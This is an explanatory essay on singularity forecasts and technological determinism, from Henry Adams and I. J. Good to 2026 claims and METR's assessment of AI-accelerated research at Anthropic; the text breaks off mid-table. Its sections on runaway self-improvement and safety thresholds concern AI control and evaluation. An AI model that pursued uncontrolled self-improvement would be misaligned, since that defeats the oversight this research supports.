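# Technological singularity forecasts and technological determinism, from the 1960s futurists to 2026

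## What singularity forecasts and technological determinism claim

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical change becomes so fast or so great that human affairs cannot continue as before. Mathematicians, computer scientists, novelists and company founders have forecast one since the mid-twentieth century, mostly based on the growth of computing, and many have given a date. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own course, which largely determines how society changes. The term is used mostly by critics, and hardly anyone applies it to their own views. Critics of the forecasts, including Theodore Roszak in *The Cult of Information* (1986), have objected that the forecasts treat technology as a force that sets its own course and that they serve the interests of the people who sell technology.

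In 2026 some of the forecasters said the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "We're now, like, in the singularity", and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Six days after the podcast came out, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, because AI could not yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun, citing AI's first work at the frontier of science (Clark 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders used the word for a turning point after which AI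 drives change faster than people can keep up.

Part of the disagreement is that these people mean different things by "singularity." AI could drive change faster than anyone can follow without being able to redesign itself, so Sydney's objection does not refute the claim that Kahn reported. Altman also seems to use the word loosely. When he published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, he made clear that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement (Fortune, 2025).

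### Three claims under one name

People have long used "singularity" to mean different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. In one, progress becomes infinite at a finite date, though Sandberg doubted that more than a few people believed this. In another, the singularity is the middle of an S-shaped logistic curve, when change stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is close to the reverse of what most people mean. Most uses fall into three groups: change keeps accelerating, the future becomes impossible to forecast, or machines that improve machines set off a runaway process.

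Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had already separated these three and given each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one. These distinctions are still the most useful way to analyze a forecast.

The modest claim about acceleration is that technical change feeds on itself, so it runs faster now than 500 years ago, and ran faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect the next decades to bring only as much change as the last ones will therefore expect too little. The strong claim, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that a forecaster can therefore use them to predict when a given technology will arrive. But an exponential curve has no special point, because it grows at the same percentage rate everywhere and never becomes infinite at a finite date.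 Anyone who names a year for the singularity has first had to choose which height on the curve counts as one.

The claim about forecasting comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because minds greater than human ones would by then be making the decisions. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can know anything about what comes after that point. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. But a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict that it will win. The strong claim confuses being unable to predict the moves with being unable to predict the outcome.

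In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the runaway process, which he called an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The core claim is only that this loop exists. The strong claim also requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is below one, each round produces less improvement than the last and the process dies out.

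Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts two strong claims. The strong claim about forecasting rules out any such prediction, and the strong claim about the runaway holds that the old doubling time would no longer apply once machines did the designing. Forecasters routinely make this mistake. Sandberg observed that Vinge's own essay mixes several of the meanings, which leads people to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A faster chip, for instance, is evidence of acceleration, but not that machines designing better machines would set off a runaway.

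### What Ulam reported

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, who died on 8 February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about how technology kept speeding up and ways of living kept changing. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

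This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often treat it as a saying of von Neumann's. Ulam put the preceding sentence, on how human interests may change and scientific curiosity may cease, in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words, but not the sentence about the singularity. He gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of the people present came up with the word. The sentence already appears in the same form in an earlier archived draft, which Ulam (1957) sent to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, with the remark that it was "written in haste". Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Von Neumann had died almost eleven months before Ulam sent the draft, so he could not correct it.

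The passage also doesn't mention intelligent machines. Vinge, who quoted it, concluded that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". The difference mattered to Vinge because he considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity and thought that without them there would only be a glut of technical riches. So the remark is about accelerating progress, and perhaps about the limits of forecasting. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no single limit, unlike a function that simply grows to infinity. The two mathematicians would have known the difference, but nobody can now say whether either of them meant the technical term or was using "essential" as an ordinary adjective.

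In the same memoir, Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the fighting, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had been mistaken because he took too exclusively rational a view of how historical events come about.

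The idea predates von Neumann. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, traced it to the historian Henry Adams, who by 1909 had extended a law of acceleration from coal to human thought.

### The two theses of technological determinism

"Technological determinism" also covers more than one claim. In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999) separated a theory of technology from a theory of society and found one much more convincing than the other. The first, called the *autonomy thesis* here, is that technology follows its own course. The second, the *social-effect thesis*, is that this course decides how society changes. A person can hold either thesis without the other.

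The strong form of the autonomy thesis holds that technology is an independent, self-propelling force outside society and beyond human control, as a page from Aberystwyth University describes it. The weak form holds that existing technology limits and suggests what can come next, which gives development a momentum that people can redirect but not easily stop. The classic evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected inventions that several people had made independently, and asked whether the steamboat was inevitable once the boat and the steam engine existed. MacKenzie and Wajcman answered that many of these apparent duplicates differ in important ways. They accepted that new technology mostly grows out of old technology, but saw the old technology as a stock of resources that engineers can use in more than one way, for purposes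 that come from outside it. They also worried about the political effect of the mistake, because people who believe that technology just changes will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it.

The stirrup is the usual example of the strong form of the social-effect thesis. The historian Lynn White argued that it created feudal society. In his account, the stirrup made mounted shock combat possible by letting a rider strike from horseback without falling off, and only a class of landed warriors could afford the horses, armour and training. But MacKenzie and Wajcman noted that the stirrup did not make Anglo-Saxon England feudal before the Norman Conquest. Other conditions contributed among the Franks, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. The weak form survives this objection, since a technology can favour some social arrangements over others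 without dictating any, but prediction remains difficult. The political theorist Langdon Winner suggested that plutonium-based nuclear power might push states towards closer surveillance to prevent theft, but by 1999 the modest recycling of spent fuel had led to no such loss of civil liberties.

Definitions of weak, or soft, determinism vary in strength. In UC San Diego's *CSE 175*, a course on the ethics of information technology, it means only that technology is one influence among many, which almost nobody denies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) used a stronger version, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. This is the version worth debating. He found it in recent scenarios of AI gradually displacing human control, because in them society slides towards catastrophe without organised opposition.

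### Why a date needs the autonomy thesis

A second page from Aberystwyth University links determinism to forecasting on the grounds that a theory with a single cause would, if true, have great predictive power. A typical forecast date depends heavily on whether such a theory is true. The forecaster picks a quantity, such as the computing power of the largest machines, finds its doubling time *d*, and assumes that the event requires *R* times today's amount. The wait is then *d* × log₂*R*. If *d* is two years and *R* is 1,000, the wait is about ten doublings, or twenty years. If governments cut budgets or customers lose interest and *d* rises to three years, the wait becomes thirty years.

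Nothing in the formula guarantees that *d* will hold still. The forecaster has to bring that assumption from outside, and the assumption is the autonomy thesis: the pace does not depend, or does not depend much, on what people decide in the meantime. The strong form would license a single year. The weak form gives a window, which is roughly how Vinge proceeded when he said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based this largely on the trend in hardware. (His *R* was no firmer than anyone's *d*. At a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain, while others suspected a gap of up to ten. With a doubling every two years, that is the difference between twenty years and sixty-six.)

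Forecasters can respond to this problem in two ways, but neither solves it. One is to predict how people will act as well. Vinge argued that even governments in deadly fear of the singularity would keep working towards it, because each would expect a rival to get there first, and that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". On this account society drives the technology, but in a way that no decision can alter, which for the purpose of predicting dates amounts to the autonomy thesis. The other way is to claim only that the singularity is likely. Vinge's later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) calls it "not at all a sure thing", though still the likeliest outcome short of catastrophe. Fisher and Severini made the same distinction between writers who think a transformation inevitable and those who, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it likely provided that current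 trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The second group has less to prove, but its assumption that current trends will continue still relies on the autonomy thesis.

A forecast can also bring about its own fulfilment. Jedlička recalled the textbook case of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. If firms invest to keep up with a predicted curve, the curve may well hold, and the date may prove right because firms acted on the forecast, which is nearly the opposite of technological autonomy. So a forecast that came true would not by itself show that technology had set its own course.

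Unlike a dated forecast, an undated claim such as "If people build a machine that can design better machines, a runaway will follow" assumes nothing about when, or whether, anyone will build the machine. But it does imply that if someone does, the autonomy thesis, whatever its merits up to now, will be literally true from then on.

A forecast needs the social-effect thesis to get from a date for a machine to a date for a break in human affairs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says of the present claims that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, since companies have to redesign their work and governments have to learn. Predicting the end of the human era directly from laboratory progress therefore requires the thesis in something like its strong form. The social break could even come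 before the technological one. Jedlička used the name "social singularity" for a break in society that comes from people expecting the technological singularity, whether or not it has arrived.

### Chronology and kinds of evidence

The names that recur, by the date of the statement or book in question; Roszak is the only critic among them.

- 1909: Henry Adams
- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam, on John von Neumann
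- 1965: I. J. Good
- 1983: Vernor Vinge
- 1986: Theodore Roszak
- 1988: Hans Moravec
- 1993: Vernor Vinge
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil
- 2024: Ray Kurzweil
- 2025: Sam Altman
- 2026: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jack Clark

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and none can replace another. An argument can show that a runaway follows from certain premises, but only measurement can show whether the premises hold. A growth curve records what has happened, and using it to predict a date requires assuming that the same causes will continue to act. The original wording of forecasts establishes what people predicted, which they tend to remember as better than it was, but the forecasts that survive are the famous ones and may not be typical of their time. Grading forecasts produces a score that depends on how the grader interprets vague phrases, and a bad score for the forecasts of 1970 does not refute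 one made in 2026. Surveys of experts measure opinion and how it changes. Figures on unemployment and investment can show whether forecasts come and go with the business cycle, but they don't settle what causes what. Critical reading like Roszak's reveals assumptions and interests, but a forecaster who stands to profit may still be right. The history of computing bears most directly on the autonomy thesis because it can show who chose what and what else they might have chosen. However, it covers only machines already built, and nobody can rerun it with different governments and customers.

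## The argument that machines will design better machines

I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of a 1965 paper. Turing had come close to it in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this remark among the early arguments, though Turing expected machines to improve by learning, while Good described machines that would design their own successors.

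Good left out a step. With the step put back, the argument has four premises:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. A designer better than any human can design a better machine than humans have managed, so the first ultraintelligent machine can improve on itself.
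4. Each new machine can do the same for its successor, by a step at least as large and in less time. (Good did not state this premise, and it carries the weight.)

Conclusion: if anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third premise has a small gap, because a machine that people discovered by luck or copied from a brain might be unable to improve on its own design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closed the gap by requiring that people reach the first machine by a method that they or the machine can extend.

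The fourth premise is a much bigger assumption. A machine that designs a slightly better one does not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. Good asserted this step without arguing for it, writing in 1959 that an explosion would "clearly" occur and in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one. Chalmers called the assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Gizmodo called Good's paragraph "a simple and elegant proof", but the argument works only if one already accepts the proportionality thesis.

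Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### How Good's dates moved

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects Good's guesses about when this would happen. In 1959 Good thought a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, putting its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. His estimate assumed that people would build one within a century, which he called odds-on.

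In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date, this time for the whole sequence up to the explosion. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the potential of a human baby would mostly be a matter of money, and the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a few percent more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. He estimated the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

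In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. By 1970 he had a more specific estimate of about 1994, give or take ten years.

So his central estimate moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, which means it receded faster than the calendar advanced. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a useful artificial brain, an explosion and an ultraintelligent machine are different events. The 1965 and 1970 statements are also compatible with each other. Still, Good was clearly stretching his timetable, and even the late end of his last range, 2004, passed without an ultraintelligent machine. (Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, were about as hopeful in those years.)

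The argument stayed the same as the predicted dates changed. Good's dates were guesses about how long people would need to build the first machine, which his premises didn't address. His prediction about the engineering was more accurate. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", decades before neural networks became the standard way to build AI.

### What Vinge added

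Vernor Vinge first stated the idea in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, where he made a stronger claim than Good had, with less explanation. Vinge thought people could be more certain that a singularity would come than about how it would happen. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Fisher and Severini identified this passage as the first published claim that the technological singularity was inevitable.

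In his 1993 essay, Vinge supplied the missing processes by listing four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer could become intelligent on its own, a large network could "wake up" together with its users, people could become superhuman through close links to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. He suspected that linking people to machines would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

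Having four routes makes the forecast vaguer but also harder to refute, because a proof that computers can't think would rule out only one of them. Good's loop fits the first route best, since software that designs software can repeat the cycle quickly, while biologists who breed or edit more intelligent people must wait for each generation to grow up. Vinge thought the hardware trend behind his dates mattered for the first three routes but not for the fourth.

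Fisher and Severini noted that Vinge's argument from competition, in which fear of rivals keeps everyone going, was also new in 1993. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 looks a lot like what he described. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow the pace at which it improves AI models. In October the company filed a prospectus for selling its shares. After reading it closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan was AI that improves AI, that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it, and that it would not slow down alone. Competition of this kind makes a unilateral halt unlikely, which is a weaker conclusion than Vinge's. A company that keeps going because its rivals do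 might still stop if they agreed to stop too.

Vinge gave a specific window, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, always some fixed distance ahead. That window has four years left. Vinge also described how his forecast could fail, which few forecasters do. If brains were far more powerful than most people thought, or if machines could not think at all, Vinge expected hardware progress to start leveling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. The world would have very powerful computers and a golden age of sorts, but progress would then end.

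### A worked example

Suppose the first generation of machines takes 20 years to design, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The tenth generation then takes about two weeks and the twentieth about twenty minutes, and any number of generations fits within 40 years. If the first generation takes *T* years and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the last, the total approaches *T*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below one. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases that limit from 40 years to 200.

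The fraction *r* is how much more work each improvement takes than the last, divided by how much faster each generation designs than the last. People often treat these two quantities as one. In the table, every generation designs twice as fast as the one before, and only the work changes.

| Growth in work per generation | Years for the first four generations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | All generations fit into 40 years |
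| 1.5 times | 20, 15, 11.3, 8.4 | All generations fit into 80 years |
| 2 times | 20, 20, 20, 20 | A steady pace with no end date |
| 3 times | 20, 30, 45, 67.5 | Each generation takes longer than the last |

In the bottom row, each generation of machines is twice as good at design as the one before, but progress slows because each improvement takes more effort than the previous one saved. Machines can therefore design better machines without ever producing an intelligence explosion.

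Short design times aren't sufficient either. If the first new generation is 10 percent better than its predecessor and each later gain is half the one before, then infinitely many generations end up only about 21 percent better than the starting point, even if they all arrive within a week. The fourth premise therefore has to cover the size of the steps as well as their speed.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

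The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that the growth the hypothesis needs is implausible. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

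An 18-fold rise in effort does not by itself rule out a runaway. Spread over some twenty doublings, it means that each doubling took about 15 percent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also made engineers twice as fast at designing chips, *r* in the table would have been below 0.6 and the process would have accelerated sharply. Engineers clearly did not speed up that much, since in 2014 they had chips with about a million times as many components to help them, and the industry still needed many more engineers. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much design ability a better machine provides, and only partly about how fast the problems get harder. Thorstad also argued that in many fields, enormous growth in computing power has brought only modest growth in what computers can do.

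Chalmers had argued in 2010 that small differences in ability between people can make enormous differences to what they design. His example was Turing, who was not many times more intelligent than the average person but helped invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing of importance. On this view, a 10 percent gain in intelligence could easily lead to a further gain of more than 10 percent. The example works well against the idea that returns to intelligence are always small. It is weaker against the idea that they shrink, because it compares people who faced the same problems at the same time, and a slightly more talented successor to Turing would have faced harder problems.

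Thorstad's other main objection is that bottlenecks limit the speedup. Designing a machine takes experiments, factories and waiting as well as thought, and speeding up one part does not speed up the others. A simple example comes from the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Suppose programmers spend half their time writing code and half on other work that the code strictly depends on. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as much in the same time.

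A commenter on Vinge's essay made a similar objection in 1998, in a collection put together by the economist Robin Hanson. He observed that in physics, adding a simple term for resistance is enough to remove a singularity. In the 40-year example, if every generation takes one extra unavoidable year, for a factory or a long test, the total time no longer has a limit. After about ten generations and 50 years, the pace settles at roughly one generation a year. But if each generation is still twice as capable as the last, ability doubles every year. People living through that might not care that the growth is only exponential, so the objection is much weaker against the singularity people worry about than against the strict mathematical version.

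Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone, because both are guessing at *r*. METR (2025) reported that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI agents automate AI research, while others doubt the effect would be nearly that large.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training and staffing, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not try the unreleased models. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

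Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it rose afterwards. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them, which matters because a model can help build its successor without ever being released.

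*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models later improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica noted that adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Part of the apparent speed-up could also come from a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025. Most of the METR team judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

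METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that help from AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought other causes had played a large part a year earlier. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on Thorstad's objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards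 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He also wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw one because they were looking for it.

In informal emoji polls, the staff told METR that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work, compared with the twofold speedup in overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, tried to reconcile the two figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by working backwards from the doubling. Capability depends on computing power as well as on algorithms, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. That takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms,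 or about four to nine times. Cotra rounded this up to about ten, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas faster.

If that is roughly right, the figure already reflects diminishing returns and bottlenecks, since ten times the labour produced twice the progress. Cotra's last adjustment also complicates the case for a runaway, because it implies that AI has to speed researchers up by more and more just to keep progress at its doubled rate. Cotra still thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on whether the next models raise labour enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the problems. To find out, METR would need to repeat the measurement for several generations of models in a row, because one comparison of two periods can't show whether the acceleration compounds.

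Designing a better machine involves deciding what is worth trying, as well as completing well-specified tasks that someone can grade. METR tested public models on both later in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America summarized them in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So far, the evidence from Anthropic mostly concerns people who design machines with a great deal of help, whereas Good's premise was about machines that design them better than any person.

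### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, meeting it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reported that the private version of the same document was less definite, and that METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress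 and "what we expect from future models", not on anything it had seen current models do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

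Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, because a safety rule should trigger before the danger arrives. Citing it as proof that the runaway has begun uses one forecast to confirm another. METR's factor of two is better evidence, despite the redactions, because it describes something that has already happened.

### An argument without a date

The failures of the 1970s, including Good's missed date of 1978, don't count against his argument, because nobody had built the machine it is about. By the same reasoning, decades of faster chips don't support it. The argument would be clearly refuted if someone built a machine that outdoes every human engineer and progress then slowed, but that test would come late. Until then, the most useful evidence would come from repeating measurements like METR's as AI takes over more of the work, to see whether the speed-ups are growing or shrinking.

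A conditional argument can still be a reason to act. People who see a one in ten chance that someone will build such a machine in the next decade, and an even chance that it would then set off a runaway, should put the chance of both at one in twenty. They can decide that this is worth preparing for without predicting a date. But they need separate grounds for each estimate, and Good's paragraph provides some grounds for only the second.

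Chalmers, the argument's most careful defender, claimed only that human-level AI would come "before long," meaning within centuries, unless something prevented it. He could get little more than that from philosophy alone. Vinge needed a hardware trend to predict a range of years, and Ray Kurzweil needed a theory of growth curves to predict a single year.

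## Growth curves extended to infinity

Before Kurzweil, Henry Adams (1909), Heinz von Foerster (1960) and the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) each took a single year from a growth curve, and all of their dates have passed. They needed a curve steeper than an exponential, because an exponential is still finite in any given year.

### Three equations

In the table, *N* is the quantity that grows, *N*₀ is its starting value, *t* is time, and *r*, *a* and *L* are constants.

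| Growth | Change per unit of time | Amount at time *t* | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *rN* | *N*₀ exp(*rt*) | Doubles at fixed intervals forever |
| Hyperbolic | *aN*² | *N*₀ / (1 − *aN*₀*t*) | Infinite at *t* = 1/(*aN*₀) |
| Logistic | *rN*(1 − *N*/*L*) | *L* / (1 + (*L*/*N*₀ − 1) exp(−*rt*)) | Levels off at *L* |

The finite date comes from the squared term in the second row. The percentage growth rate stays at *r* under exponential growth, but under hyperbolic growth it is *aN*, which rises with *N*. Dividing *dN/dt* = *aN*² by *N*² and integrating gives 1/*N* = 1/*N*₀ − *at*. So 1/*N* falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*aN*₀), when *N* becomes infinite.

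Since *aN*₀ is the initial growth rate, a population that starts out growing by 2 percent a year, and whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size, becomes infinite in 50 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, like the design times of 20, 10, 5 and so on, which add up to 40 years.

Any power of *N* above one also gives a finite date, but the date depends heavily on the power. With *N* to the power 1.1 instead of 2, the same population would take 500 years to become infinite.

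The logistic curve has a limit, *L*, which hardly affects the early data. If a quantity starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and has a limit of 1,000, the logistic curve reaches 31 after five years and the exponential reaches 32. A researcher whose measurements are off by a few percent can't tell the two apart, or tell whether the limit is a thousand or a million. After ten years the logistic curve is at 506 and the exponential at 1,024, and after fifteen years they are at 970 and 32,768. With errors of around 7 percent, the limit becomes detectable only about four doublings before the exponential curve reaches it.

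### Henry Adams's square roots

The historian Henry Adams first measured acceleration by coal output. In a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* dated 1904, he noted that world output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He wrote that at that rate of progress, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. But doubling every ten years produces a large but finite increase, about a thousandfold in a century. World energy use rose about tenfold in the twentieth century.

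Adams spent years looking for something to measure history by. According to Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, he tried great men and then economics before settling on physical energy, and the dynamos at the Paris Exposition of 1900 gave him his symbol for it. At the time he expected the acceleration to end badly, and he wrote to a friend that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up the speed.

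Adams finished his second attempt, an essay, on 1 January 1909. It was published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). He divided history into phases of thought, as a chemist divides water into ice, liquid and steam. He first tried to describe society's acceleration with the law of gravity, using a comet that fell towards the sun in 1843, but found that society had sped up far more than the comet. He then used what he called the electric law of squares, under which each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts the square root of the previous phase's length.

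Henry Adams calculated that each phase of history lasted the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. He gave the Mechanical Phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it had to last 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last √300, about seventeen and a half years by his reckoning, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last about four years more and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

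Adams also gave an alternative in which the Mechanical Phase lasted 400 years and ended in 2000. The next phase would then last 20 years and the one after it about four and a half, which gives a date of about 2025. He called the effect on the last phase negligible, which is true of its length, but the change moves the date by more than a century.

An essay from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, used only Adams's later date, 2025, and credited ChatGPT with beating his prediction by a few years. This reading is generous to Adams, who first calculated 1921 and offered 2025 in case a physicist insisted on waiting another hundred years.

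The square-root rule is also mathematically flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so if Adams had counted in months, the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905. When the phases are measured in years, repeated square roots shrink towards one. If Adams had not stopped after the Ethereal Phase, the next phase would have lasted about two years, the one after it about 17 months, and every later one more than a year, so the series would have gone on forever.

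Adams estimated that society's power had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. On its own, that is compatible with ordinary exponential growth, which does not imply a finite end date. His prediction that thought would end came from his analogy with electricity. He was fairly open about this. He told physicists to "assign new values" to the variables if his arrangement did not fit the facts, and he allowed that the current of thought might stop flowing and leave a long stationary period.

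### Von Foerster's infinite population

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation for the world's population in *Science*. Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster's group suggested that this might be wrong for a species that can communicate, because more people can form a bigger coalition against nature, so that each of them does better. Hart (2026) writes in *News just in* that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

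The group let the growth rate rise with some power of the population and used the data to find the power. They collected 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula, in which *t* is the year:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to one that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbolic one in the table. Over nearly two thousand years, the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

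The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen said that the exact day was a joke and pointed out that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years.

For 1960, the formula starts with the 66.87 years left until 2026.87. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The next table compares the formula's results with United Nations population estimates.

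| Year | Years left | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 39.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

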